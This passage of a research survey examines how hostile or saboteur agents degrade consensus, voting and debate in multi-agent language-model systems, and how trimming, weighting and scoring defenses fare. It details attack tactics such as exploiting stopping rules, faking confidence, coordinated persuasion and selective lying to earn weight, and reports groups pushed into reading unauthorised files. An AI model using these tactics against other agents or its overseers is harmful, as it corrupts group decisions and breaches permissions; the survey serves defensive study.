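However, the two sets of instructions differ in more than the warning. The version without the warning also tells agents that everyone is honest and that they should trust each other. The version with the warning is inconsistent, because one line says all agents must propose the same number to win and another says only the honest ones must. An agent that follows the first line will keep waiting for a saboteur that never agrees. The instructions for the stopping vote mention that malicious agents may never agree, but a small model could easily miss this.

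El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a different game. Four agents each send one word to the others, then choose to cooperate or play safe. Each earns 10 points if all four cooperate. An agent that plays safe always earns 3, but an agent that cooperates earns nothing if anyone else plays safe. When each agent saw messages from only two of the other three, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds if they knew about this restriction and in 100% if they didn't.

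Part of that gap has another cause, because the instructions that left out the restriction also left out the number of players. The same change raised cooperation from 70% to 100% when agents could see every message and there was nothing to hide. Still, in both experiments agents coordinated worse when their instructions gave them reasons to doubt, though nobody was working against them. A designer who wants to warn agents about saboteurs should first measure how much the warning worsens coordination when there are none.

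### The vote to stop

Berdoz and colleagues next put one to four saboteurs in a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. The saboteurs could announce any number and give any explanation, but they couldn't send different messages to different agents, pose as someone else or block messages. Even one saboteur made the success rate fall sharply. Groups that failed usually ran out of time, and few stopped with an invalid result, such as honest agents holding different numbers.

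This pattern partly reflects the saboteurs' goal and instructions. They won if time ran out or if the game stopped while the honest agents still disagreed, and they were advised that voting to continue was usually best. They had no preferred number to promote, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether saboteurs could lead a group to a number of their choice.

That advice exploits the stopping rule, which counts the saboteurs among the agents whose consent it needs:

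| Saboteurs | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest votes needed if saboteurs vote to continue | Honest votes needed if saboteurs vote to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

With three or four saboteurs, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round, so one honest agent can block the decision by continuing to wait. Occasional lapses do less damage. If the honest agents hold the same number and each votes to stop 90% of the time, all eight will vote to stop in 43% of rounds, and the group will probably stop within two or three rounds. A fifth saboteur would bring the group to thirteen agents and the threshold to nine votes, so the eight honest agents could never stop the game by themselves.

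The table also shows that the stopping rule can't explain the harm done by the first saboteur, because six honest votes are enough to satisfy the rule with or without that saboteur. The saboteur must either have kept the honest agents from settling on the same number or made them doubt that they had. Berdoz and colleagues do report that saboteurs could stall agents' progress towards a common number.

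A lower threshold would be harder to block, but it would also make it easier for saboteurs to end the game too early. With four saboteurs voting to stop, the two-thirds rule already needs only four honest agents to vote too soon, and a simple majority rule would need only three. Under a rule that needs everyone, a single saboteur can block success. In El Mir and colleagues' game, full cooperation was impossible once one agent promised to cooperate and then never did. The honest agents cooperated 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, after they had seen the promise broken.

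It may be better to replace the stopping vote with a trusted program that ends the game when two-thirds of the announced numbers match. Eight honest agents who announce the same number would meet that threshold with up to four saboteurs in the group, and no honest agent would have to judge whether the others agree.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, ran an experiment without a stopping vote. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o had ten rounds to arrive at the same number between 0 and 20. They succeeded 95% of the time when a fourth agent was harmless, 86% when it was a saboteur with written instructions, and 83% when it was a saboteur trained for the purpose. These losses fall far short of a collapse, but the absence of a vote may not be the reason, because the groups were also smaller than Berdoz and colleagues' and used a different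 model. The percentages are averages over ten mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral agents, with 50 runs of each, and results varied a lot between mixtures. In two of the ten, the groups reached agreement more often when the instructed saboteur was present than when it was absent.

Allowing more time doesn't necessarily help groups with a saboteur reach agreement. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) reports on groups of four to eight honest agents with one saboteur, and measures agreement only among the honest agents. Extra time helped some of these groups, with 8–12% reaching agreement between rounds 30 and 50. But 62–66% still hadn't agreed after 50 rounds, compared with 35–48% of groups without a saboteur.

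### Removing extreme numbers

Anand and Pappas also used no stopping vote. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and again had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents sent each other numbers without explanations and saw only those from the previous round. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds, no matter who had first proposed it.

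With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 bound allows up to seven saboteurs. The groups often failed with far fewer. These are the success rates in sets of ten runs of different lengths:

| Saboteurs | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The failures with two and six saboteurs are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a working procedure exists for such groups, not that agents will reach agreement when they have only been told to agree.

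Anand and Pappas then added part of such a procedure, the trimming rule that discards the f highest and f lowest numbers. A program trimmed the list before each agent saw it, and the model then chose its next number as before. With two or four saboteurs, this raised the success rate to between 90% and 100% at all three temperatures they tried. (Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.) At the highest temperature, no group with saboteurs had succeeded without trimming.

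Trimming also helped groups without saboteurs. In one test, the program removed the six highest and six lowest numbers whether the group had zero, two or four saboteurs. All 30 runs succeeded. Without trimming, even the groups with no saboteurs succeeded only 60% of the time. Removing twelve numbers in a group of 15 leaves each agent just two or three from the middle of the range, so it can hardly choose badly. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from giving a weak model an easier problem.

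In a second network, where agents heard from only some of the others, groups usually reached agreement even with up to four saboteurs, and trimming helped little. Anand and Pappas conclude that trimming matters less when the network is already robust. Their main experiment seems to conflict with this, because trimming helped most there even though every agent heard from every other, which is the most robust arrangement possible. Perhaps agents in the second network did better because they had fewer numbers to read.

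These rates are rough. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 72%. With two saboteurs, no trimming and the usual temperature, success rates in the paper's sets of ten runs range from 10% to 70%, with no clear relation to the length of the runs.

### Success beyond the bound

With trimming, the groups kept agreeing even with more than seven saboteurs. This doesn't refute the bound, which means only that once there are too many saboteurs, every procedure is vulnerable to some attack, though not necessarily to all of them.

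These saboteurs used an attack that trimming easily defeats. Some had instructions to announce numbers near 50 and others numbers near 0, to drive the honest agents apart, but trimming removes such extremes. The saboteurs also didn't know about the trimming. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler saboteur could announce numbers within the honest agents' range, which trimming might not catch.

Their saboteurs also sent every agent the same number, so they never used the attack that produces the bound. Suppose eight saboteurs can send different numbers to different agents. Eight honest agents hold 20 and the other seven hold 30. The saboteurs send 20 to the first group and 30 to the second. Each honest agent now has 23 numbers, including its own, and removes the eight lowest and the eight highest. The first group is left with seven 20s and the second with seven 30s, so neither group has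 any reason to change its number, however many rounds they play.

With seven saboteurs, the same attack fails. Each agent in the second group removes seven numbers from each end and is left with one 20 among its 30s. If it moves to the average of the remaining numbers, the gap between the groups begins to shrink.

The saboteurs in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment couldn't send conflicting messages either, so the problem in both experiments was easier than the one the bound applies to. The untrimmed groups still failed at it.

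### Stronger models

Both experiments used small models, which may be the main reason for their low success rates. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, on a task that is harder in some ways. Groups of 36 agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, and each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents would earn £0.20 each if everyone chose red and £0.15 if everyone chose blue, and these payoffs were reversed for the other half. No agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed.

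GPT-5.6 Sol's groups agreed in 129 of 180 games. Groups running on six older open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160, though the two sets of games didn't cover all the same conditions. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. In one type of network, when messages reached everyone, the smallest open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, succeeded in all 30 games, while a version of the same model with 24 times as many parameters sent no messages and never succeeded.

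GPT-5.6 Sol did well largely because its agents readily gave up their preferred colour and followed their neighbours. Following neighbours worked poorly in a network of nine groups of four with only a few links between groups. An agent whose own group has settled on red sees mostly red, even if most of the network is blue, so it stays with red. In this network, none of 30 games ended in agreement without messages, compared with 18 of 30 when agents could message their neighbours.

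Agreement also depends on what the agents tell each other. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave each of four agents one private fact and had them estimate how many workers a business would need in three roles. The agents ran on six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and nobody told them to agree. After ten rounds, all their estimates were within one worker of each other in 92.9% of runs when they shared explanations, and in 8.8% when they shared only numbers. On a harder task with six agents, where some facts duplicated or cancelled others, agents that shared explanations agreed in 41.7% of runs.

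This experiment had a right answer, so Gao could compare agreement with accuracy. On the harder task, with explanations, the median of the agents' estimates was right in 68.3% of runs, but the agents still disagreed in nearly half of those, so accepting only unanimous answers would have discarded many correct ones. Results also varied greatly between models. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on the right answer in all 40 runs, while groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol did so in five. Gao set every model to low reasoning effort, which may have worsened some models' results.

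Neither experiment included saboteurs, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the two saboteur experiments with models this strong. A fair repeat would need equally strong saboteurs, since a model that coordinates better may also be better at preventing coordination. It should also use a question with a right answer. A saboteur can do little harm except by preventing a decision when any number is acceptable, but if one answer is right, it may do more harm by helping the group agree quickly on a wrong one.

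## How much do lying agents change the outcome when agents talk before voting?

A hostile agent that can only cast a ballot controls one vote. If the agents talk first, it can also persuade honest agents to change their votes. Suppose a group of eleven contains two hostile agents, and seven of the nine honest ones have the right answer. Without discussion, the right answer wins seven votes to four. If the hostile agents persuade two of those seven to switch, the right answer loses six to five.

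Counting only the planted agents therefore understates the danger when a group discusses a question before voting. How much it understates the danger depends on how easily honest agents give up right answers. Most models tested in 2024 often abandoned right answers when a single agent was hostile. In a September 2026 test, groups running on a much stronger model rarely lost a right answer, even when three of five agents were hostile.

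### One persuader among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of three agents, one of them hostile, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each agent gave an answer with its reasons, read the others' answers and answered again, for three rounds in total. A majority vote then decided the group's answer. The hostile agent was told to defend a particular wrong answer throughout.

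The hostile agent generally lowered the group's accuracy by between 10 and almost 40 percentage points. Some of that loss would have occurred without any discussion, because one hostile ballot among three usually means that both honest agents have to be right. The effect of talking shows up in the difference between the vote in the first round, before any agent had seen the others' answers, and the vote in the last. The hostile ballot counts in both. These are the changes, averaged over the four subjects:

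| Model | Change in the vote's accuracy | Honest agents won over, out of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 points | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 points | 0.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 points | 0.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 points | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 points | −0.2 |

With GPT-3.5, one planted agent in effect gained 0.7 extra votes in a group where two votes win. With GPT-4o, it had fewer supporters at the end than at the start, so on balance the honest agents that had picked its answer by mistake moved away from it. (The last column somewhat overstates the loss of right answers, since some of the agents won over had started with a different wrong answer.)

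Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds on the questions about misconceptions, and agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy between the first round and the last as smaller groups did. When the hostile agent drafted several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing one, GPT-4o's groups lost 5 points on these questions over the debate, instead of gaining 2.6 as they had before. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped with most models but not all.

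### An effective number of hostile votes

Let c be the conversion rate, meaning the probability that an honest agent that would have voted for the right answer votes for a wrong one after the discussion. If talking has no other effect, a group with f hostile agents does as badly on average as a group that votes without talking and contains

$$H = f + c\,(n - f)$$

hostile voters. H is the effective number of hostile votes, the planted agents plus the converted honest ones. The formula counts a share c of all honest agents as converted, including some that would have been wrong anyway. That makes it comparable with the earlier results, where each hostile voter also takes the place of an honest one that might have been wrong. Either way, the expected number of right votes is (n − H)p, so H can replace f in the earlier limit for large groups, f/n < 1 − 1/(2p).

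*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate c. In the study, groups of three agents debated hard mathematics problems for five rounds. When all three agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B and one was hostile, at least one of the two honest agents abandoned a right answer on 30.8% of the problems that both had solved at the start. If the agents had voted without debating, the right answer would have won two to one on every problem that both honest agents had solved, but after the debate it would have lost its majority on those 30.8%.

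The conversion rate for a single agent is lower, unless the two honest agents always gave way together. If they never did, it is half as high, so c lies between 15.4% and 30.8%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, measured a far lower rate for GPT-4o on other questions, at most 3.3%. Applied to a group of eleven with two hostile agents and p = 0.75, these rates give:

| Conversion rate | Effective hostile votes | Majority of eleven is right | Share of planted agents a large majority can outweigh |
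|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ballots only) | 2.0 | 83% | 33% |
| 3.3% | 2.3 | 79% | 31% |
| 15.4% | 3.4 | 57% | 21% |
| 30.8% | 4.8 | 29% | 4% |

The earlier tables for silent voting are nearly right at the low persuasion rate but useless at the highest, because a handful of persuaders in a group of a hundred would then be enough to defeat the group.

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for a group of eleven, where a fifth of what an honest agent reads comes from hostile agents, compared with half in a group of three. But the table assumes that agents give way independently, and copies of one model that read the same argument may all give way at once.

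The order of speaking also matters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent was misinformed but not hostile, and the others couldn't tell it was misinformed. They adopted its answer in 0–17% of cases when it spoke first and 24–62% when it spoke last. A designer can remove the advantage of speaking last by having all agents answer at the same time in each round.

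### When one agent writes the answer

Some systems replace the vote with a final agent that reads what the others wrote and decides the answer. This agent can overrule the majority when the minority has a better argument, but it can also be persuaded by a worse argument.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a system of seven agents. Three draft answers, three more read the drafts and write their own, and the last combines those into a final answer. One hostile agent lowered the system's score on a general test of chatbots from 49.2% to 37.9%, which cancelled the whole gain from combining models. (The score is the share of answers that a judging model preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for length.)

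In the worst case Wolf and colleagues found, one hostile agent cut accuracy on reading comprehension from 92.8% to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that the final agent scored alone without the passage. The final agent couldn't see the passage, and the others had only parts of it. The hostile agent was in the second row, ignored the drafts, and argued against the right answer as well as for a wrong one. But two of the three arguments the final agent read came from honest agents, which know the right answer in this set-up, so a vote among the three would have been right by two to one. In Wolf and colleagues' other tests, agents that had received a wrong answer and argued for it in good faith did less damage than hostile ones.

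In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without giving any agent a hostile goal. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5 points out of 100 in hierarchies, where one agent compares the work of others; by 10.5 in flat groups, where all agents talk to each other; and by 23.7 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next.

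Chains plausibly do worst because no agent in a chain sees a second version of the work. The size of the gap is less certain because the systems did not all do the same tasks. Coding suffered most of the four tasks, dropping 22.6 points, and one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems did only coding, while both hierarchies did all four. The planted errors sometimes improved results, in one case by 12.1% in a debate between two agents with a judge.

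### Honest agents that lead others astray

Discussion can turn a group's right answer into a wrong one even if no agent is hostile or deliberately faulty, because weak agents can also do harm. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the majority vote before discussion with the vote after two rounds of it.

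The vote was less accurate after the discussion in 21 of 30 comparisons. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but all ten groups did worse on common-sense questions. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group of two Mistral agents and one Llama agent fell from 40% to 28%. Discussion helped some other groups, including one with all three models, which rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same test.

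More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whomever they are talking to. They told the agents they would score points only for correct answers, but the agents gave up right answers about as often as before.

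Confidence can have a similar effect. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly gave a true answer and another, planted to mislead, gave a false one confidently and emotionally. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues study hostile peers that try to sway an agent deciding for the group, varying the number of peers, their capability, and the length and style of their arguments.

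Conformity helps a hostile agent in two ways. The hostile agent may persuade an honest agent to change its answer, and that changed answer then puts pressure on the next agent. Wynn and colleagues found that agents that had kept their correct answers in the first round of discussion were less resistant to changing them in the second.

### Does discussion correct more than it corrupts?

Debate can also help honest agents correct each other's mistakes. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents debate logic puzzles in which they had to work out which characters always lie, which always tell the truth and which do either. None of the agents was hostile, though some were much weaker than others. Debate raised the agents' average accuracy from 35% to 77% on the smallest puzzles, and from 23% to 45% on larger puzzles with eight characters.

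The group's accuracy on the smallest puzzles rose even more, from 17% to 69%, but that comparison is harder to trust because a supervising model could settle ties and the initial 17% was oddly low, only half the accuracy of the group's average member.

Whether discussion helps depends on both kinds of change. Let r be the probability that an honest agent with a wrong answer ends up with the right one. After the discussion, an honest agent is right with probability

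$$p' = p(1-c) + (1-p)\,r$$

which exceeds p only if r/c is greater than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.35, as in the smallest puzzles, discussion helps as long as r is more than about half of c. At p = 0.75, r has to be more than three times c, and at p = 0.9 more than nine times. Good agents have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. At p = 0.75, with a conversion rate of 15.4%, the discussion would have to correct more than 46% of wrong answers just to break even.

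A group is hardest to correct once most of its agents are wrong. Wu and colleagues studied agents that began a discussion round in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved to the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. Agents in a right majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. The agents in these wrong majorities were mistaken, not lying, but if a hostile agent won over a majority early, weak models would probably stay with the wrong answer, as they did in Amayuelas and colleagues' longer debates.

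A hostile agent may also take the place of one that would have corrected the others. Nilayam and colleagues started with three honest Llama agents, which were right on 42% of the hard mathematics problems after the debate. When an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them, the honest agents' accuracy rose to 71%. When the replacement was hostile, their accuracy fell to 22%. That is 20 points lower than in the original group, and 49 points lower than with the honest agent the designer thought they were adding.

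Swapping in the same kind of honest agent also protected groups that already had a hostile member. In the all-Llama group with one hostile agent, replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b cut the share of problems with lost right answers from 30.8% to 6.1%. Part of the improvement may arise because the honest agents being counted now include gpt-oss-120b, which may hold on to its answers better than the Llama agent it replaced.

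Groups running on GPT-4.1 reacted much less to a hostile member. On the same mathematics problems, honest agents lost right answers about as often with a hostile copy of GPT-4.1 in the group (9.1%) as without one (8.7%). But on a set of science problems, the rate rose from 0.4% to 7.3%, so groups that resist a hostile member on one kind of question may not resist it on another.

### Tests with current models

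Liu and colleagues published the most recent test in September 2026 and included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models then available. Five agents answered questions that required looking things up in a set of documents, then read each other's answers and revised their own. An honest sixth agent, the orchestrator, read the results and decided. Three of the five were hostile and defended the same wrong answer, so they would have won any majority vote.

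The attack usually failed to make the orchestrator give a wrong answer. Of the questions the group answered correctly without an attack, it got 28.3% wrong under attack with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages match 15 of 53 questions, 4 of 58 and 2 of 61, so the difference between the two newer models could easily be chance. The attack may have had no effect with Astra. Even when hostile GPT-4o agents pursued other aims, such as wasting computation, the group's answer went wrong on 1.9% to 3.8% of questions.

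Few honest agents changed sides in this attack on GPT-4o, which is the source of the 3.3% conversion rate given earlier, so most of the damage must have come from the orchestrator's decision. In one run, the question was which film had earned the most worldwide. Both honest agents first named *Avatar*. After three hostile agents named *Avengers: Endgame*, both honest agents called the evidence unclear, and the orchestrator followed the majority. A conversion rate can miss this kind of retreat because the honest agents don't adopt the false answer. In a vote, though, an agent that withdraws still reduces the right answer's lead by one vote, half as much as an agent that changes sides.

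Coordination made the attack stronger. The group's answer went wrong on 28.3% of questions when the three hostile agents agreed on a wrong answer, 11.3% when each picked its own, and 5.7% when they sent different answers to different agents. Conflicting messages can split a group that has no one trusted to count the votes, but here a single orchestrator decided for everyone.

The GPT-4o groups were much worse at resisting dangerous actions than false answers. When the hostile agents asked for a file that the task didn't authorise anyone to read, the group read an unauthorised file in every run. When they asked for unauthorised changes, the group committed a violation in 96% of runs. Even when the hostile agents pushed only for a wrong answer, violations occurred in about half of the runs.

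These results don't show how well new models would resist a capable liar. Liu and colleagues changed the model in every role at once, so the newer models may have been better at spotting false claims or worse at making them when instructed to. The second explanation is plausible. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an informal game in which current models took turns as saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the others only on their second try, GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

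Other recent evidence suggests that agents with the same information seldom change their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), honest committees of two or three agents discussed opinion questions, and members switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns, whichever models the committee combined. Such questions have no right answer. Agents that can't check a claim may be easier to persuade, like the final agent that hadn't seen the passage in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

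Designers can measure their own group's conversion rate by recording each agent's answer before and after discussion, once with a planted hostile agent and once without. They need both runs because agents also change their answers on their own, and attributing those changes to the hostile agent would greatly exaggerate its influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider questions on which a group of five had disagreed, even though they weren't shown the others' answers.

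## Does weighting or filtering votes restore the guarantee?

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some voters are more reliable than others. Designers have proposed weighting votes, discarding suspicious ones, and rewarding honest voting. Some of these methods make groups of honest agents slightly more accurate. None restores the jury theorem's guarantee against a hostile agent that knows how the method works, and some give such an agent more influence than it would have if all votes counted equally.

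As shown earlier, no way of counting anonymous votes helps once the share of attackers who know the right answer reaches 1 − 1/(2p). Beyond that point, a method has to use information besides the votes, such as how confident each agent is, how good its reasoning looks, how it answered earlier questions, or how much money it stands to lose. The extra information helps only if hostile agents can't fake it.

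### Weighting by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method lets a group of seven language-model agents answer correctly when six are malicious.

Zheng and colleagues measure an agent's confidence in one of two ways. The simpler is to ask the agent for a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The other uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They average the activations over the answer and feed the result to a simple classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The classifier tells right answers from wrong ones about 85% of the time in mathematics and 93–95% of the time on a safety task.

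Each agent then adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. Next, the group chooses the answer whose supporters are the most confident on average, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. An answer held by one agent with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats an answer held by six agents with a confidence of 0.90.

The six "malicious" agents in the tests were just weaker than the honest agent. In some tests they ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest agent ran on GPT-4o mini. In others they ran on Llama 3 and the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1. The published prompts ask every agent to solve the problem, and none asks an agent to mislead. In one mathematics test, 70% of the agents' first answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time, which is too often for agents trying to mislead the group.

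Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. In the tests that used activations, one in seven initial answers was right, the rate expected if only the stronger model ever succeeded. The method then chose the right answer to all ten questions on both tasks, in every network they tried. This is some evidence that activations can reveal the one competent agent in a group, but it doesn't show that they can reveal a liar. The method also needs access to every agent's activations, and an attacker running its own agent could supply false ones.

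Stated confidence did much worse on the safety task. The questions sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, so the agents should have answered them. When all seven agents could see each other's answers, the group got three of the ten questions right. It got eight right in a pilot with the same models and questions, where agents exchanged answers without stating their confidence. Ten questions are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the confidence scores didn't help. One reason may be that the prompt asked agents how sure they were that they should answer, not how sure they were that their response was right.

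Lee and colleagues tested the method with one agent in seven lying about its confidence. This agent repeated a weaker model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. In a fully connected group, the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, fell from 81% to 50% on 100 mathematics problems. On 30 common-sense questions, the accuracy of agents running on GPT-5 fell from 85% to 17%. A better model offers little protection because the rule makes agents adopt the most confident answer even if they think it is wrong.

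### Scores from separate evaluators

An agent can't inflate its own score if other agents do the scoring. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) divides the group into workers, which answer the question independently, and evaluators, which score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The group chooses the answer with the best combined score.

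This design has no leader. In some earlier systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so several hostile leaders in a row can waste many rounds. In Jo's simulation, the delay grew with the number of hostile agents in two designs with leaders, but stayed at about 221 seconds in the design without a leader.

Jo combines the scores with a geometric median. The method treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space, then finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. If each evaluator gave only one score, this would be the ordinary median. Extreme scores pull the geometric median much less than they pull an average.

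The method answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. Jo didn't hold either vote, but assumed that a two-thirds vote would accept an answer about a third of the way down the evaluators' ranking and that a majority vote would accept one from the middle. The result therefore shows that the answers the evaluators ranked highest were right more often than those they ranked lower, not that the method beats a plain majority vote among the workers.

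Jo tested resistance to hostile evaluators on a single question. These evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to every other answer. With eight honest evaluators, the group chose a right answer when there were up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the hostile worker's answer when there were seven.

An honest majority of eight evaluators to seven wasn't enough, probably because the hostile evaluators all gave identical scores and pulled the geometric median towards one point, while the honest ones disagreed and partly cancelled each other out. Ordinary medians of the total scores would have done better in this case, giving the best right answers 66 out of 100 and the hostile worker's answer 39.

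Jo also simulated the hostile workers crudely, by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random, and no honest evaluator gave the hostile answer more than 39 points. One of the honest workers made a mistake that the evaluators found much harder to spot. If a single hostile evaluator had given that wrong answer full marks and every other answer zero, the wrong answer's median total would have been 85, against 84 for the best right answer. The number of hostile evaluators a group can withstand therefore depends on how well the honest ones can tell right answers from plausible wrong ones.

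### Scores from each receiver

In Lee and colleagues' version of trimming for written answers, each agent rates its own answer and those of its neighbours. It discards up to f of the lowest-rated answers, but only ones it rated below its own. It then reads the remaining answers and revises its own.

If the network has enough links and no agent has more than f unreliable neighbours, every answer that a reliable agent keeps is rated at least as high as the lowest-rated answer from any reliable agent. This guarantee is only about ratings, so a reliable agent can still keep a wrong answer if it is rated higher than that lowest-rated answer.

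The method resisted the lying agent much better than confidence weighting did. Accuracy fell only from 81% to 78% for the agents running on GPT-4o mini, and from 83% to 82% for those running on GPT-5. In a harder test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile agents. After six rounds, the honest agents were right 93% of the time, compared with 10% under confidence weighting.

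However, all four honest agents in that last test had started with the right answer to every problem. A plain majority vote before any discussion would have been right every time, by four votes to three. Discussion lowered accuracy by seven percentage points, even with the filter. It also took 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for a plain vote.

Exchanging answers makes more sense when agents can learn from each other. In groups of small models with one hostile agent, the weaker honest agents improved from 42% to 55% on 500 mathematics problems, and the stronger ones improved from 68% to 72%.

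The hostile agents in all these tests repeated a weaker model's answers and didn't try to persuade anyone. A capable attacker could write a convincing proof with one hidden error, or include instructions for the scoring model to give full marks. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident honest agent may rate its own wrong answer above its neighbours' right ones and discard theirs.

### Weights from earlier answers

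A designer can also judge agents by their records. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that if errors are independent and every answer is equally likely to be right beforehand, the best rule gives an agent with accuracy pᵢ the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{(m-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where m is the number of options. With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time has 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time.

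Designers often don't know the right answers to earlier questions, so Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the agents agree. If two agents make independent errors on questions with two options, the probability a that they agree satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

With three agents, knowing how often each pair agrees narrows the agents' accuracies to two possibilities. For example, if the three pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, the agents could be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Ai and colleagues choose between these possibilities by assuming that every agent does at least as well as guessing, but a hostile agent can violate that assumption.

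The experiments combined four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, on three sets of questions. The best methods beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the 91.0% of the best single model. Accuracy rose more, from 17% to 25%, on questions where at least two models gave the same wrong answer. None of the experiments included hostile voters.

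An attacker that lies only on the questions it cares about keeps a good record, so weighting votes by past accuracy gives it extra influence. Suppose a group has ten honest agents, each right 60% of the time, and one attacker that knows every answer but lies on one question in ten. The attacker is right 90% of the time, so its vote counts as much as 5.4 honest ones. On the questions where it lies, the group is right only 17% of the time, compared with 63% if all votes counted equally. Capping the attacker's weight at twice that of an honest agent would raise this accuracy to 38%.

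Several attackers can also make each other look accurate by always giving the same answers, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Letting unsure agents abstain

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proposes that agents use their own track records to decide whether to vote. Each agent answers a series of practice questions and privately learns which answers were right. It votes on the real question only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above one half. An agent that starts with no idea of its accuracy and needs more than 50% confidence votes if it got more practice questions right than wrong.

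In Karge's simulations, half of the agents are 75% accurate and the other half are 35% accurate. After 19 practice questions, about 99% of the better agents would vote, but only about 9% of the worse ones. In a group of 50, this raises the probability of a correct majority from about 73% to about 99%. Requiring too much confidence makes results worse, because good agents abstain too.

Karge proves that the jury theorem for voters of unequal accuracy still holds for such groups, as long as every competent agent has some minimum chance of voting. Karge suggests using the method to reduce false claims by groups of language models, but leaves testing this to future work.

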